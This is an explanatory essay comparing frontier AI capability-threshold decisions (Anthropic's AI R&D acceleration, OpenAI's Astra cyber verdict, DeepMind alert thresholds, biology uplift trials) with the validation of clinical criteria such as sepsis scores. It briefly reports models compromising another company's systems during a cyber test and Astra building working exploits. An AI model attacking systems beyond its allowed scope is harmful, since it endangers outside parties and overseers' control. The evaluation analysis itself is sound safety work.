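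METR had meanwhile begun its own investigation, which took 11 weeks between August and October and gave it unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

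The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

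A cut-off of 2 is well inside the range of uncertainty, so small choices can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had exceeded 2, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

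The exact wording of a threshold can also determine whether a model crosses it. Suppose progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, so that AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's policy as requiring that overall progress has doubled, or that the company expects it to, and that AI is a plausible cause. On that reading, this case crosses the threshold. But Anthropic's phrase in September, a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration", could mean that AI has to account for the whole doubling, in which case the threshold is not crossed.

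Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days after METR's report, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision.

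METR is more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic can therefore agree about the present danger but disagree about whether the models crossed the threshold. This is reasonable if a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is high, since a late verdict would then defeat its purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures lag behind events and would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

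### Astra: from suspected to confirmed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

In between, it collected increasingly specific evidence. Contamination might explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so the rebuilt test, which used 20 serious flaws made public more recently, was better evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version and used far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

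Experts then led assessments against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Working attacks on real targets are much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, just as measles virus in a specimen is stronger evidence than a rash.

Even so, the published evidence fits the definition only loosely. The condition that OpenAI appears to have applied requires working attacks of every severity on "many" hardened systems without human intervention. The published examples are one browser, one operating system and one browser component. OpenAI may have tested more, but it has not said how many systems count as "many", or how much the experts who led the assessments guided the model. Someone who applied the definition strictly to the public evidence might have classified the model as only a "probable" case.

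That would have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had acted before the verdict. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Earlier, it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its models compromised another company's systems during a cyber test. It held some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

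"Cannot rule out" thus served the same purpose as "suspected" in a surveillance definition, which is to justify precautions while the investigation continues. By the time of the verdict, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests OpenAI used to test whether it could be tricked into helping with disallowed cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

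The two possible mistakes also differed in severity. A false positive would have delayed a product and restricted some legitimate security work, while a false negative could have put a tool for attacking critical systems into general use.

### Google DeepMind's alarm below the threshold

Google DeepMind formally includes the earlier grade in its method. For each critical capability level, it runs early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold set below that level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may not have the dangerous ability, but a later version might acquire it within months. The company uses that time to test more thoroughly and prepare safeguards.

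In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a set of cyber challenges had reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability level. A broader assessment found that the model had not reached the level itself.

Nonspecific tests suit an alert threshold because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. It doesn't matter much if strong but harmless models set off the alert, provided that dangerous ones almost always do. Doctors use a low Centor cut-off in the same way when they choose whom to test for strep. Somebody still has to judge what the further tests show, however.

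### Who can check the verdict

Anthropic's biology verdict depends heavily on a few people. If the three chemistry experts' ratings were 3, 3 and 0, the median is 3, equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist, but the mean is 2, which is only a time-saver. One more expert could move either figure considerably. The public account doesn't explain the disagreement, which a medical team would normally investigate by checking whether the experts had used the model differently or applied the scale differently.

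The outside checks are also uneven. METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, but Anthropic's report on the model describes no comparable independent review of the CB-2 decision. Outsiders served as expert testers and graded the team exercise, but they judged the model's performance, not whether the evidence as a whole supported the verdict. Such a review is feasible, since SecureBio has published one of a broader Anthropic risk report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some powers over the company's governance, can now demand an outside audit of such risk reports but has not done so.

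Even when outsiders review a developer's decision, readers may not be able to see the evidence behind the review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR wrote its summary on Mythos 5.2 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. These arrangements are much better than no outside access, but the public still has to trust METR's interpretation of data the public cannot see.

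Like Anthropic and OpenAI, other AI companies generally leave their decision rules vague. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally had not quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

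### The case for overall judgement

Developers have good reasons not to decide by a fixed rule. On a test of whether models can run covert political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Under a fixed rule, that score would have been enough to conclude that the model had a dangerous ability. Anthropic instead called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and its targets were simulated people.

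Developers who rely on judgement can also count evidence that nobody planned to collect. The two unknown flaws that Astra found were not among the 20 in OpenAI's test, so a rule based on the test score alone would have ignored some of the best evidence. Similarly, weeks of daily use by Anthropic's researchers cover far more kinds of work than CoBench does.

Research on sore throats gives this argument some support. In the few studies that compared them, scoring rules were about as accurate as doctors' own judgement or only slightly better. But those doctors had seen many patients and could learn from throat cultures which of their guesses had been wrong. The people who judge AI models have seen few comparable cases, and for biology they have no equivalent test. They may also work for a company that a positive verdict would hurt. Anthropic had sound reasons for dismissing the influence result,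 but it gave them after it knew the score, and an outsider cannot tell whether it would have been equally sceptical of a reassuring result from the same test.

A developer can commit to some criteria and still use judgement on the rest. Anthropic published the 85% cutoff for CoBench in August, before it released Mythos 5.1's result, and remained free to give more weight to its staff's experience. Its expert panel has no such cutoff. A rating of 4 would be an obvious choice because it means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, which is close to what CB-2 describes, but Anthropic has not said how many experts would have to give a model that rating for it to change its verdict.

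## How clinical criteria are tested against outcomes

Anthropic's 85% mark on CoBench is an informed guess, and so is any medical cut-off that a committee settles by discussion. But researchers can check a medical cut-off later by finding out what happens to patients who meet it and to those who don't. They have done this on a very large scale for sepsis, a condition that no single test can confirm.

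### A definition that fitted too many patients

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It kills about 13 million people a year, according to Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline. A conference in 1991, which published its conclusions in 1992, defined sepsis as an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation. These signs are called the SIRS criteria, for systemic inflammatory response syndrome:

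- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats per minute
- more than 20 breaths per minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- an abnormal white blood cell count

Someone with ordinary flu can easily meet the first two SIRS criteria. In *The Natural History of the Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS)*, 68% of the 3,708 patients admitted to six hospital units met the criteria for the syndrome.

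The rule also missed people who were gravely ill. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis* (2015) examined 109,663 patients with infection and organ failure in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units. One in eight had fewer than two of the signs, so they did not count as having severe sepsis. In the last year of the data, 9% of these patients died, compared with 18% of those who met the rule. The odds of death rose by about 13% with each extra sign, with no jump at the cut-off of two.

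### Testing four scores against deaths

In 2016 a task force of 19 specialists replaced the definition of sepsis. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defined it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a "dysregulated host response to infection". Like the AI thresholds, this definition describes the condition but not how to detect it. No test measures a dysregulated response, so the task force needed signs that a hospital could record.

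Because sepsis has no reference standard, the sepsis task force chose between candidate criteria mainly by comparing them against deaths in hospital, reasoning that infected patients with sepsis die far more often than those without it. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) compared four scores in this way: SIRS, SOFA, LODS and a new score, qSOFA (quick SOFA). SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using laboratory results, treatments and examination. LODS is a more complex score of the same kind.

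In the first step, derivation, researchers build the rule. Seymour and colleagues found 148,907 hospital visits in Pennsylvania in which doctors had suspected an infection, and used a random half to derive qSOFA. They chose the cut-off for each candidate sign that best separated patients who died from those who survived, then used logistic regression with a penalty for every additional sign. Three signs remained: a breathing rate of at least 22 per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and reduced consciousness. Each earns one point, although reduced consciousness was more strongly related to death than the other two. The researchers accepted some loss of accuracy so that doctors could add up the score at the bedside.

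Next comes internal validation, on similar patients whom the researchers did not use to build the rule. A rule partly fits the accidents of the data behind it, as Little's team discovered when their first sore throat score did much worse in a second set of patients. Seymour and colleagues used the other half of the Pennsylvania visits:

| Information used to predict death | Intensive care (7,932 visits) | Elsewhere in hospital (66,522 visits) |
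|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and chronic illness only | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| The same plus SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The same plus qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| The same plus SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The same plus LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Like the Centor score's 72%, each figure is a probability, in this case that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Outside intensive care, much of the accuracy came from information about the patient before the infection. SOFA may also have been at a disadvantage there, because the researchers treated missing laboratory results as normal, and 62% of patients in the derivation half had no result for bilirubin, one of SOFA's six components.

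The last step is external validation, which tests the criteria on patients in other places. Seymour and colleagues tested qSOFA on another 706,399 visits at 165 hospitals, including one in Germany. Accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. In the German hospital, adding qSOFA to the background information raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.73. In the American veterans' hospitals, accuracy rose only from 0.73 to 0.78, but their records lacked the consciousness scale, so the score there used two signs. Other researchers later repeated the intensive care comparison on about 180,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand. The review *Sepsis* gives their results as 0.75 for SOFA, 0.61 for qSOFA and 0.59 for SIRS, the same order as in Pennsylvania.

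The task force's criterion for sepsis was an infection with a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. About 10% of patients with suspected infection and a score of 2 or more died in hospital. For patients outside intensive care, the task force recommended qSOFA, and two of its three signs should prompt a doctor to look for organ damage.

These results show that SOFA identifies infected patients who are likely to die, but not that it identifies sepsis. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis in a cohort* found that SOFA predicted death better in patients without an infection than in those with one. The score measures how badly a patient's organs are failing, whatever the cause, so the doctor still has to decide whether an infection is responsible.

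### The dispute over the bedside score

Hospitals already had general early warning scores for identifying patients whose condition was getting worse, but the 2016 study had not compared qSOFA with any of them. Churpek, Snyder and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment, Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome, and Early Warning*, using 30,677 patients with suspected infection at a Chicago hospital. The table shows their results for predicting death beside those for the Pennsylvania patients outside intensive care. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published figures.

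| Rule | Place | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, 2 or more | Pennsylvania | 64% | 65% | 1.8 |
| SIRS, 2 or more | Chicago | 94% | 12% | 1.1 |
| qSOFA, 2 or more | Pennsylvania | 70% | 78% | 3.2 |
| qSOFA, 2 or more | Chicago | 69% | 64% | 1.9 |
| MEWS, 5 or more | Chicago | 71% | 65% | 2.0 |
| NEWS, 9 or more | Chicago | 72% | 72% | 2.6 |

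MEWS and NEWS are the early warning scores, and NEWS did best. The two rows for SIRS are more surprising, because 65% of survivors fell below the cut-off in one study and only 12% fell below the same cut-off in the other. The length of time over which the researchers looked for signs probably explains part of the difference. Seymour and colleagues took the worst values from a three-day window around the first suspicion of infection, while Churpek and colleagues took the worst from the patient's whole stay on the ward or in the emergency department. The longer someone watches a patient, the more likely a fast pulse and a fever are to turn up. An AI model that gets more attempts at a test is more likely to pass it for the same reason, so a published cut-off means little unless the testers also report how long or how often they tried.

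Critics also said that qSOFA detects sepsis too late, when the organs are already failing. In Chicago, most patients who later died or entered intensive care had two SIRS signs 17 hours beforehand, but two qSOFA signs only 5 hours beforehand. Lowering the qSOFA cut-off to one sign also gave 17 hours of warning, but it caused about as many false alarms as SIRS.

The 2026 guideline strongly recommends NEWS, its successor NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA when a hospital uses a single screening tool. In a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records, qSOFA detected only 23% of sepsis cases and NEWS2 73%. The guideline again accepts SIRS for screening, although the 2016 task force had unanimously called it unhelpful for identifying sepsis. The two positions are compatible because a screening tool mainly has to avoid missing cases. NEWS2 also produces many false positives, since only 6.5% of the ambulance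 patients it flagged had sepsis.

Doctors therefore need categories between a positive screen and a diagnosis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, recommends against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test, and grades cases as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. It recommends that a patient with probable sepsis get antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate first.

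### Diabetes and damage to the eye

Death has many causes, so it is an imprecise test of a disease definition. Diabetes has a more specific outcome, retinopathy, which is damage to the small vessels of the retina caused by high blood glucose. A doctor can see and grade this damage in a photograph of the eye. If retinopathy is rare below some level of glucose and common above it, that level is a natural cut-off.

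In 1997 an expert committee convened by the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting glucose cut-off for diabetes from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L, partly because of evidence on retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Retinopathy became more common at roughly similar glucose levels in Pima Native Americans, Egyptians and participants in a national American survey. The committee also wanted the fasting test to identify about as many people as the other standard test, which measures glucose two hours after a sugary drink.

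Later studies produced conflicting evidence on whether the threshold exists. In 2008 Tien Yin Wong and colleagues examined three populations in Australia and the United States and found no consistent threshold. The 7.0 mmol/L cut-off identified fewer than 40% of the people with retinopathy. They counted even slight damage, which high blood pressure and ageing can also cause. In 2011 the DETECT-2 collaboration pooled nine studies with about 45,000 people and counted only moderate or severe retinopathy, which is much more specific to diabetes. It found a threshold between 6.4 and 6.8 mmol/L, slightly below the official cut-off. Testing a criterion against a nonspecific outcome can therefore hide a threshold that a more specific one would reveal.

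### How a validation study can mislead

Sample size is the simplest requirement. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* counts a study as large enough if at least 100 of its patients had the outcome and at least 100 did not. A test of an AI capability threshold could not meet this standard, because nobody has 100 models known to have a dangerous capability. A large study can still give the wrong answer if its design is biased.

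#### Testing only clear-cut cases

Almost any test looks good when a study compares hospital patients who have severe disease with healthy volunteers, because the comparison leaves out the mild cases and similar diseases that make diagnosis difficult in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 accuracy studies, in which designs that recruited cases and controls separately overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in cases divided by the odds in non-cases. A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling the ratio to 48 would make both figures appear to be about 87%.

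The bias is sometimes smaller. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of nine studies, excluded the four with separately recruited controls, and its results hardly changed. Those tests detect the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium, which other diseases of the spine don't produce, so easy controls may not have inflated the tests' measured accuracy much.

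#### Confirming only positive results

Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose first test was normal. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that this is good practice for patients but bad for research. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A test finds 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%. Everyone who tests positive has a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others does. The biopsies therefore cover all 70 true positives and all 90 false positives, but only 3 of the 30 missed cases and 81 of the 810 people correctly cleared. A study based on the biopsies alone would report a sensitivity of 96% instead of 70%, and a specificity of 47% instead of 90%.

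A second test helps little if it misses the same cases as the first. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results* lists the chance that both tests miss a case as one of three factors that determine the size of this bias in screening trials that use two tests in turn.

#### Letting the criteria define the disease

If doctors use a blood test to decide who has a disease, the test will agree with their decisions. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* reviewed 75 studies of antibody tests for Lyme disease and found this to be the most common problem, with many studies including antibody results in the reference standard. The same problem may have inflated the result for the lupus entry test, which was positive in 99.5% of patients, because a doctor who sees a negative result is less likely to diagnose lupus.

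Sepsis researchers avoid much of this circularity by using death as the outcome, because doctors don't use a qSOFA score to determine whether a patient has died. Admission to intensive care, which Churpek and colleagues counted in their second outcome, is a less reliable test because doctors may admit a patient for low blood pressure, one of the signs being tested.

### Agreement without an outcome

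Psychiatrists have no blood test, biopsy or retinal photograph for most of the conditions they diagnose. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two psychiatrists at Washington University in St Louis, proposed validating a diagnosis with five kinds of evidence:

1. a clear clinical description
2. laboratory findings
3. criteria that separate the condition from others
4. follow-up, to see whether patients with the diagnosis have a similar course or later turn out to have something else
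5. family studies, to see whether close relatives have the same condition more often than other people do

Robins and Guze applied this programme to schizophrenia, a diagnosis doctors had been giving both to people who stayed ill and to people who recovered well. The follow-up studies showed that criteria could predict fairly well which patients would recover. In the family studies, relatives of those who recovered tended to have mood disorders instead of schizophrenia. Robins and Guze concluded that the patients with a good outlook had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

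The programme works less well when its parts give conflicting results, and Robins and Guze gave no rule for weighing one against another. For example, follow-up may support separate diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder while family history suggests that they overlap. A 2009 Swedish study of records from more than two million families found that relatives of people with schizophrenia also had a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

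A more urgent problem in the 1970s was that psychiatrists often gave the same patient different diagnoses. The third edition of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, addressed this in 1980 with explicit lists of symptoms and rules for counting them, like the five-of-nine rule for depression. The main aim was to get clinicians to agree on diagnoses.

The field trials for the fifth edition tested whether they do. At 11 hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between a few hours and two weeks apart. The researchers measured agreement with kappa:

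kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the clinicians always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
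| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, they would agree on 58 patients by chance alone. With a kappa of 0.28, they would agree on about 70, but the second clinician would confirm only about 15 of the first one's 30 diagnoses. The trials enrolled patients as they came in, many with several disorders at once, so these figures are probably closer to ordinary practice than those from studies with selected patients and specially trained interviewers.

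Low agreement between clinicians limits how valid a diagnosis can be, because when two of them disagree about a patient whose condition hasn't changed, at least one is wrong. High agreement does not establish that the diagnosis is valid. Two nurses will nearly always agree on whether a patient has a fever and a fast pulse, which are two of the SIRS criteria, yet those criteria were a poor definition of sepsis. Likewise, even if Anthropic's biology experts all learned to give a model the same rating from 0 to 4, their agreement would not show that a model rated 3 is safe.

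### Estimating accuracy from imperfect tests

When a condition has no reference standard, statisticians can use a latent class model, which treats each patient's true diagnosis as hidden and estimates it from the pattern of results on several imperfect tests.

In this invented example, 1,000 people take three tests. Each test is positive in 240 of them. If the tests were unrelated, any two would both be positive in about 58 people, but in fact they are both positive in 136. The model assumes that the disease explains the whole excess. If the tests are independent among people with the disease, and also among people without it, then for any two tests

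P(both positive) − P(first positive) × P(second positive) = π(1 − π)(Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1)

where π is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results. Since the eight shares must add up to 100%, they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity, so the model can solve for all of them. Two tests would supply only three numbers for five unknowns, though in 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two are enough if researchers use them in two populations with different prevalence and the tests are equally accurate in both.

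| Positive tests | People |
|---|---|
| 3 | 103 |
| 2 | 98 |
| 1 | 214 |
| 0 | 585 |

Assuming that all the tests are positive equally often, fitting the model to these counts gives an estimate of 200 people with the disease, and a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for each test. Of the 240 people positive on a given test, 160 (67%) would have the disease.

But suppose that only 100 people have the disease, and another 100 have a harmless condition that triggers all three tests as often as the disease does. The counts in the table would be the same, so nothing in the results could reveal that the model had wrongly classed both groups as having the disease. Each test's actual specificity would be 82%, and only 80 of the 240 positives, or 33%, would be true positives.

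The method therefore assumes conditional independence, which did not hold for the Centor signs. With more tests, researchers can use a model that allows some of them to depend on one another. But in 2004 Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data almost equally well and still give quite different estimates of accuracy. To tell which model is right, researchers need outside information, such as results from a proper reference test on at least some of the patients.

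A latent class model of AI hazard benchmarks would probably go wrong in the same way, with general ability taking the place of the harmless condition. The latent class would most likely be strong models rather than dangerous ones.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Even a well-chosen outcome measure can mislead if doctors act on the diagnosis, because the better the treatment works, the less accurate the diagnostic rule appears. Suppose a rule flags 100 of 1,000 infected patients, and that without treatment 40 of those 100 would die, along with 18 of the other 900. The rule would have identified 69% of the deaths. If doctors treat the flagged patients and save 30 of the 40, only 10 flagged patients die. The rule then appears to have identified just 36% of the deaths, and 90 of its 100 warnings look like false alarms.

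Treatment probably explains why qSOFA did so much worse in intensive care than elsewhere. Drugs that raise blood pressure and machines that take over breathing change two of its three signs while the patient is still in danger. SOFA is less affected because it counts some of these treatments as signs of organ failure.

Treatment can also erase evidence of the infection. In a study of 325 emergency patients with severe sepsis, described by Prescott and colleagues, 31.4% of blood cultures were positive before antibiotics, but only 19.4% were positive about 70 minutes after the first dose. A researcher who had only the later cultures would have missed many bloodstream infections.

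Treatments also improve over the years. In the Australian and New Zealand data, the death rate among patients who met the old definition fell from 36% in 2000 to 18% in 2013, so meeting that definition indicated a lower risk in 2013 than in 2000. SOFA went about 30 years without an update until Ranzani, Singer and colleagues revised it in 2025, in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. They used 3.34 million intensive care records from nine countries and added newer forms of organ support. The new version predicts death only slightly better than the old one (0.79 compared with 0.77).

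Researchers can partly avoid the problem by recording the signs before treatment starts, or by choosing a wider outcome. Seymour and colleagues also counted patients who spent at least three days in intensive care, which includes many whom treatment saved. Randomising the use of the rule and comparing outcomes for all patients is more reliable. In a trial with 60,055 hospital patients, wards began using electronic qSOFA alerts at different times. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts, among patients without sepsis as well as those with it. Although qSOFA had done poorly on accuracy, the alerts still helped patients, probably because they brought a nurse or doctor to the bedside of someone who was getting worse.

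Safeguards hide outcomes in the same way. If a developer restricts a model and nobody uses it to cause a catastrophe, the restrictions may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need them. Testing a helpful-only version is like taking a blood culture before giving antibiotics. A randomised trial would be unacceptable because it would mean releasing some potentially dangerous models without safeguards and waiting to see what happened.

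## What AI evaluation has in place of outcome data

Sepsis researchers could test their scores against deaths because many infected patients die in hospital. AI developers have no comparable record for the worst harms their thresholds describe. No attacker is publicly known to have killed large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon that an AI model helped make.

West Point's Combating Terrorism Center argues that many of the AI-assisted threats people expect from terrorists are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. But Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, a mistake they call the Lucretius problem. They suggest that analysts systematically write catastrophic scenarios and then estimate the likelihood and cost of each, as an insurance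 underwriter would.

Developers can't get outcome data by experiment, because a full test would mean letting someone make and use a real weapon. Even that test would show only what one person could do with the model, and someone with more skill, money or patience might do much more.

### Six substitutes

Evaluators therefore use evidence that stops short of the harm. The table starts with the evidence furthest from it.

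| Evidence | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question tests | Virology Capabilities Test | A user, a plan and any practical work |
| Multi-step tasks | Designing biological sequences with software tools | A user, and proof that the design works |
| Expert ratings | Specialists rating a model's help from 0 to 4 | Proof that the experts are right |
| Uplift trials | Novices doing a task with and without a model | A harmful goal and a real attacker |
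| Direct demonstrations | Astra's working attacks on a browser and an operating system | A victim, and usually a defender |
| Real incidents | Criminals using a model against companies | The cases that nobody noticed |

Evidence closer to harm is generally slower and more expensive to collect. A developer can run a question test in hours, but a laboratory trial takes months, and incident data exists only if an incident occurs. Evidence closer to harm is also not always more reliable. A question test gives a precise result that bears only indirectly on harm, while an incident may be a single case with many of the facts missing.

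The meaning of an uplift trial's result depends on what the comparison group can use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes written criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines material uplift as what an adversary gains over other public research and tools, such as an internet search. In its planning exercise, Reflection AI instead compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, and participants using Beam did slightly worse. That comparison helps a company decide whether a release would add to existing danger, but it can hide a gradual rise in how much help models give. If each of ten successive models gave 10% more help than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the tenth would give 2.6 times as much help as the model before the first.

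*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which trials don't always find.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people with very little laboratory experience to use the internet but no language models. Another 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

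Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, safety training and a short course on using language models, but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

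| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the organisation behind the trial, explains that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially.

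Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

With these figures, we can interpret the null result like a negative medical test. If models had no effect, the trial would have had about a 95% chance of finding nothing significant. If they doubled the odds, that chance would have been 64%. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or 0.67, so if a doubling and no effect were equally likely beforehand, the null result lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28 and the probability falls from 50% to 22%. The trial is therefore moderately good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a smaller one.

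The secondary results suggest that the models helped a little. For cell culture, the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059) in the full group and was significant (P = 0.025) among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks, a larger share of this group reached the step.

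Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The pooled estimate uses much more of the data than the main outcome, but it is weaker as a formal test because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

#### Hands or advice?

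These models could outscore virologists on written tests, yet they helped novices little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another is that the participants used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier users did no better at cell culture. Users' belief that the models were helping also fell between the second week and the eighth.

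A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In the cloning task, participants completed a planning step on the computer before doing the work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the planning step right, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

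But many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect sets of materials, and then used the incorrect ones. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did succeed. We can't know how the others would have done with a correct plan, but manual skill was probably a smaller barrier than it first seemed.

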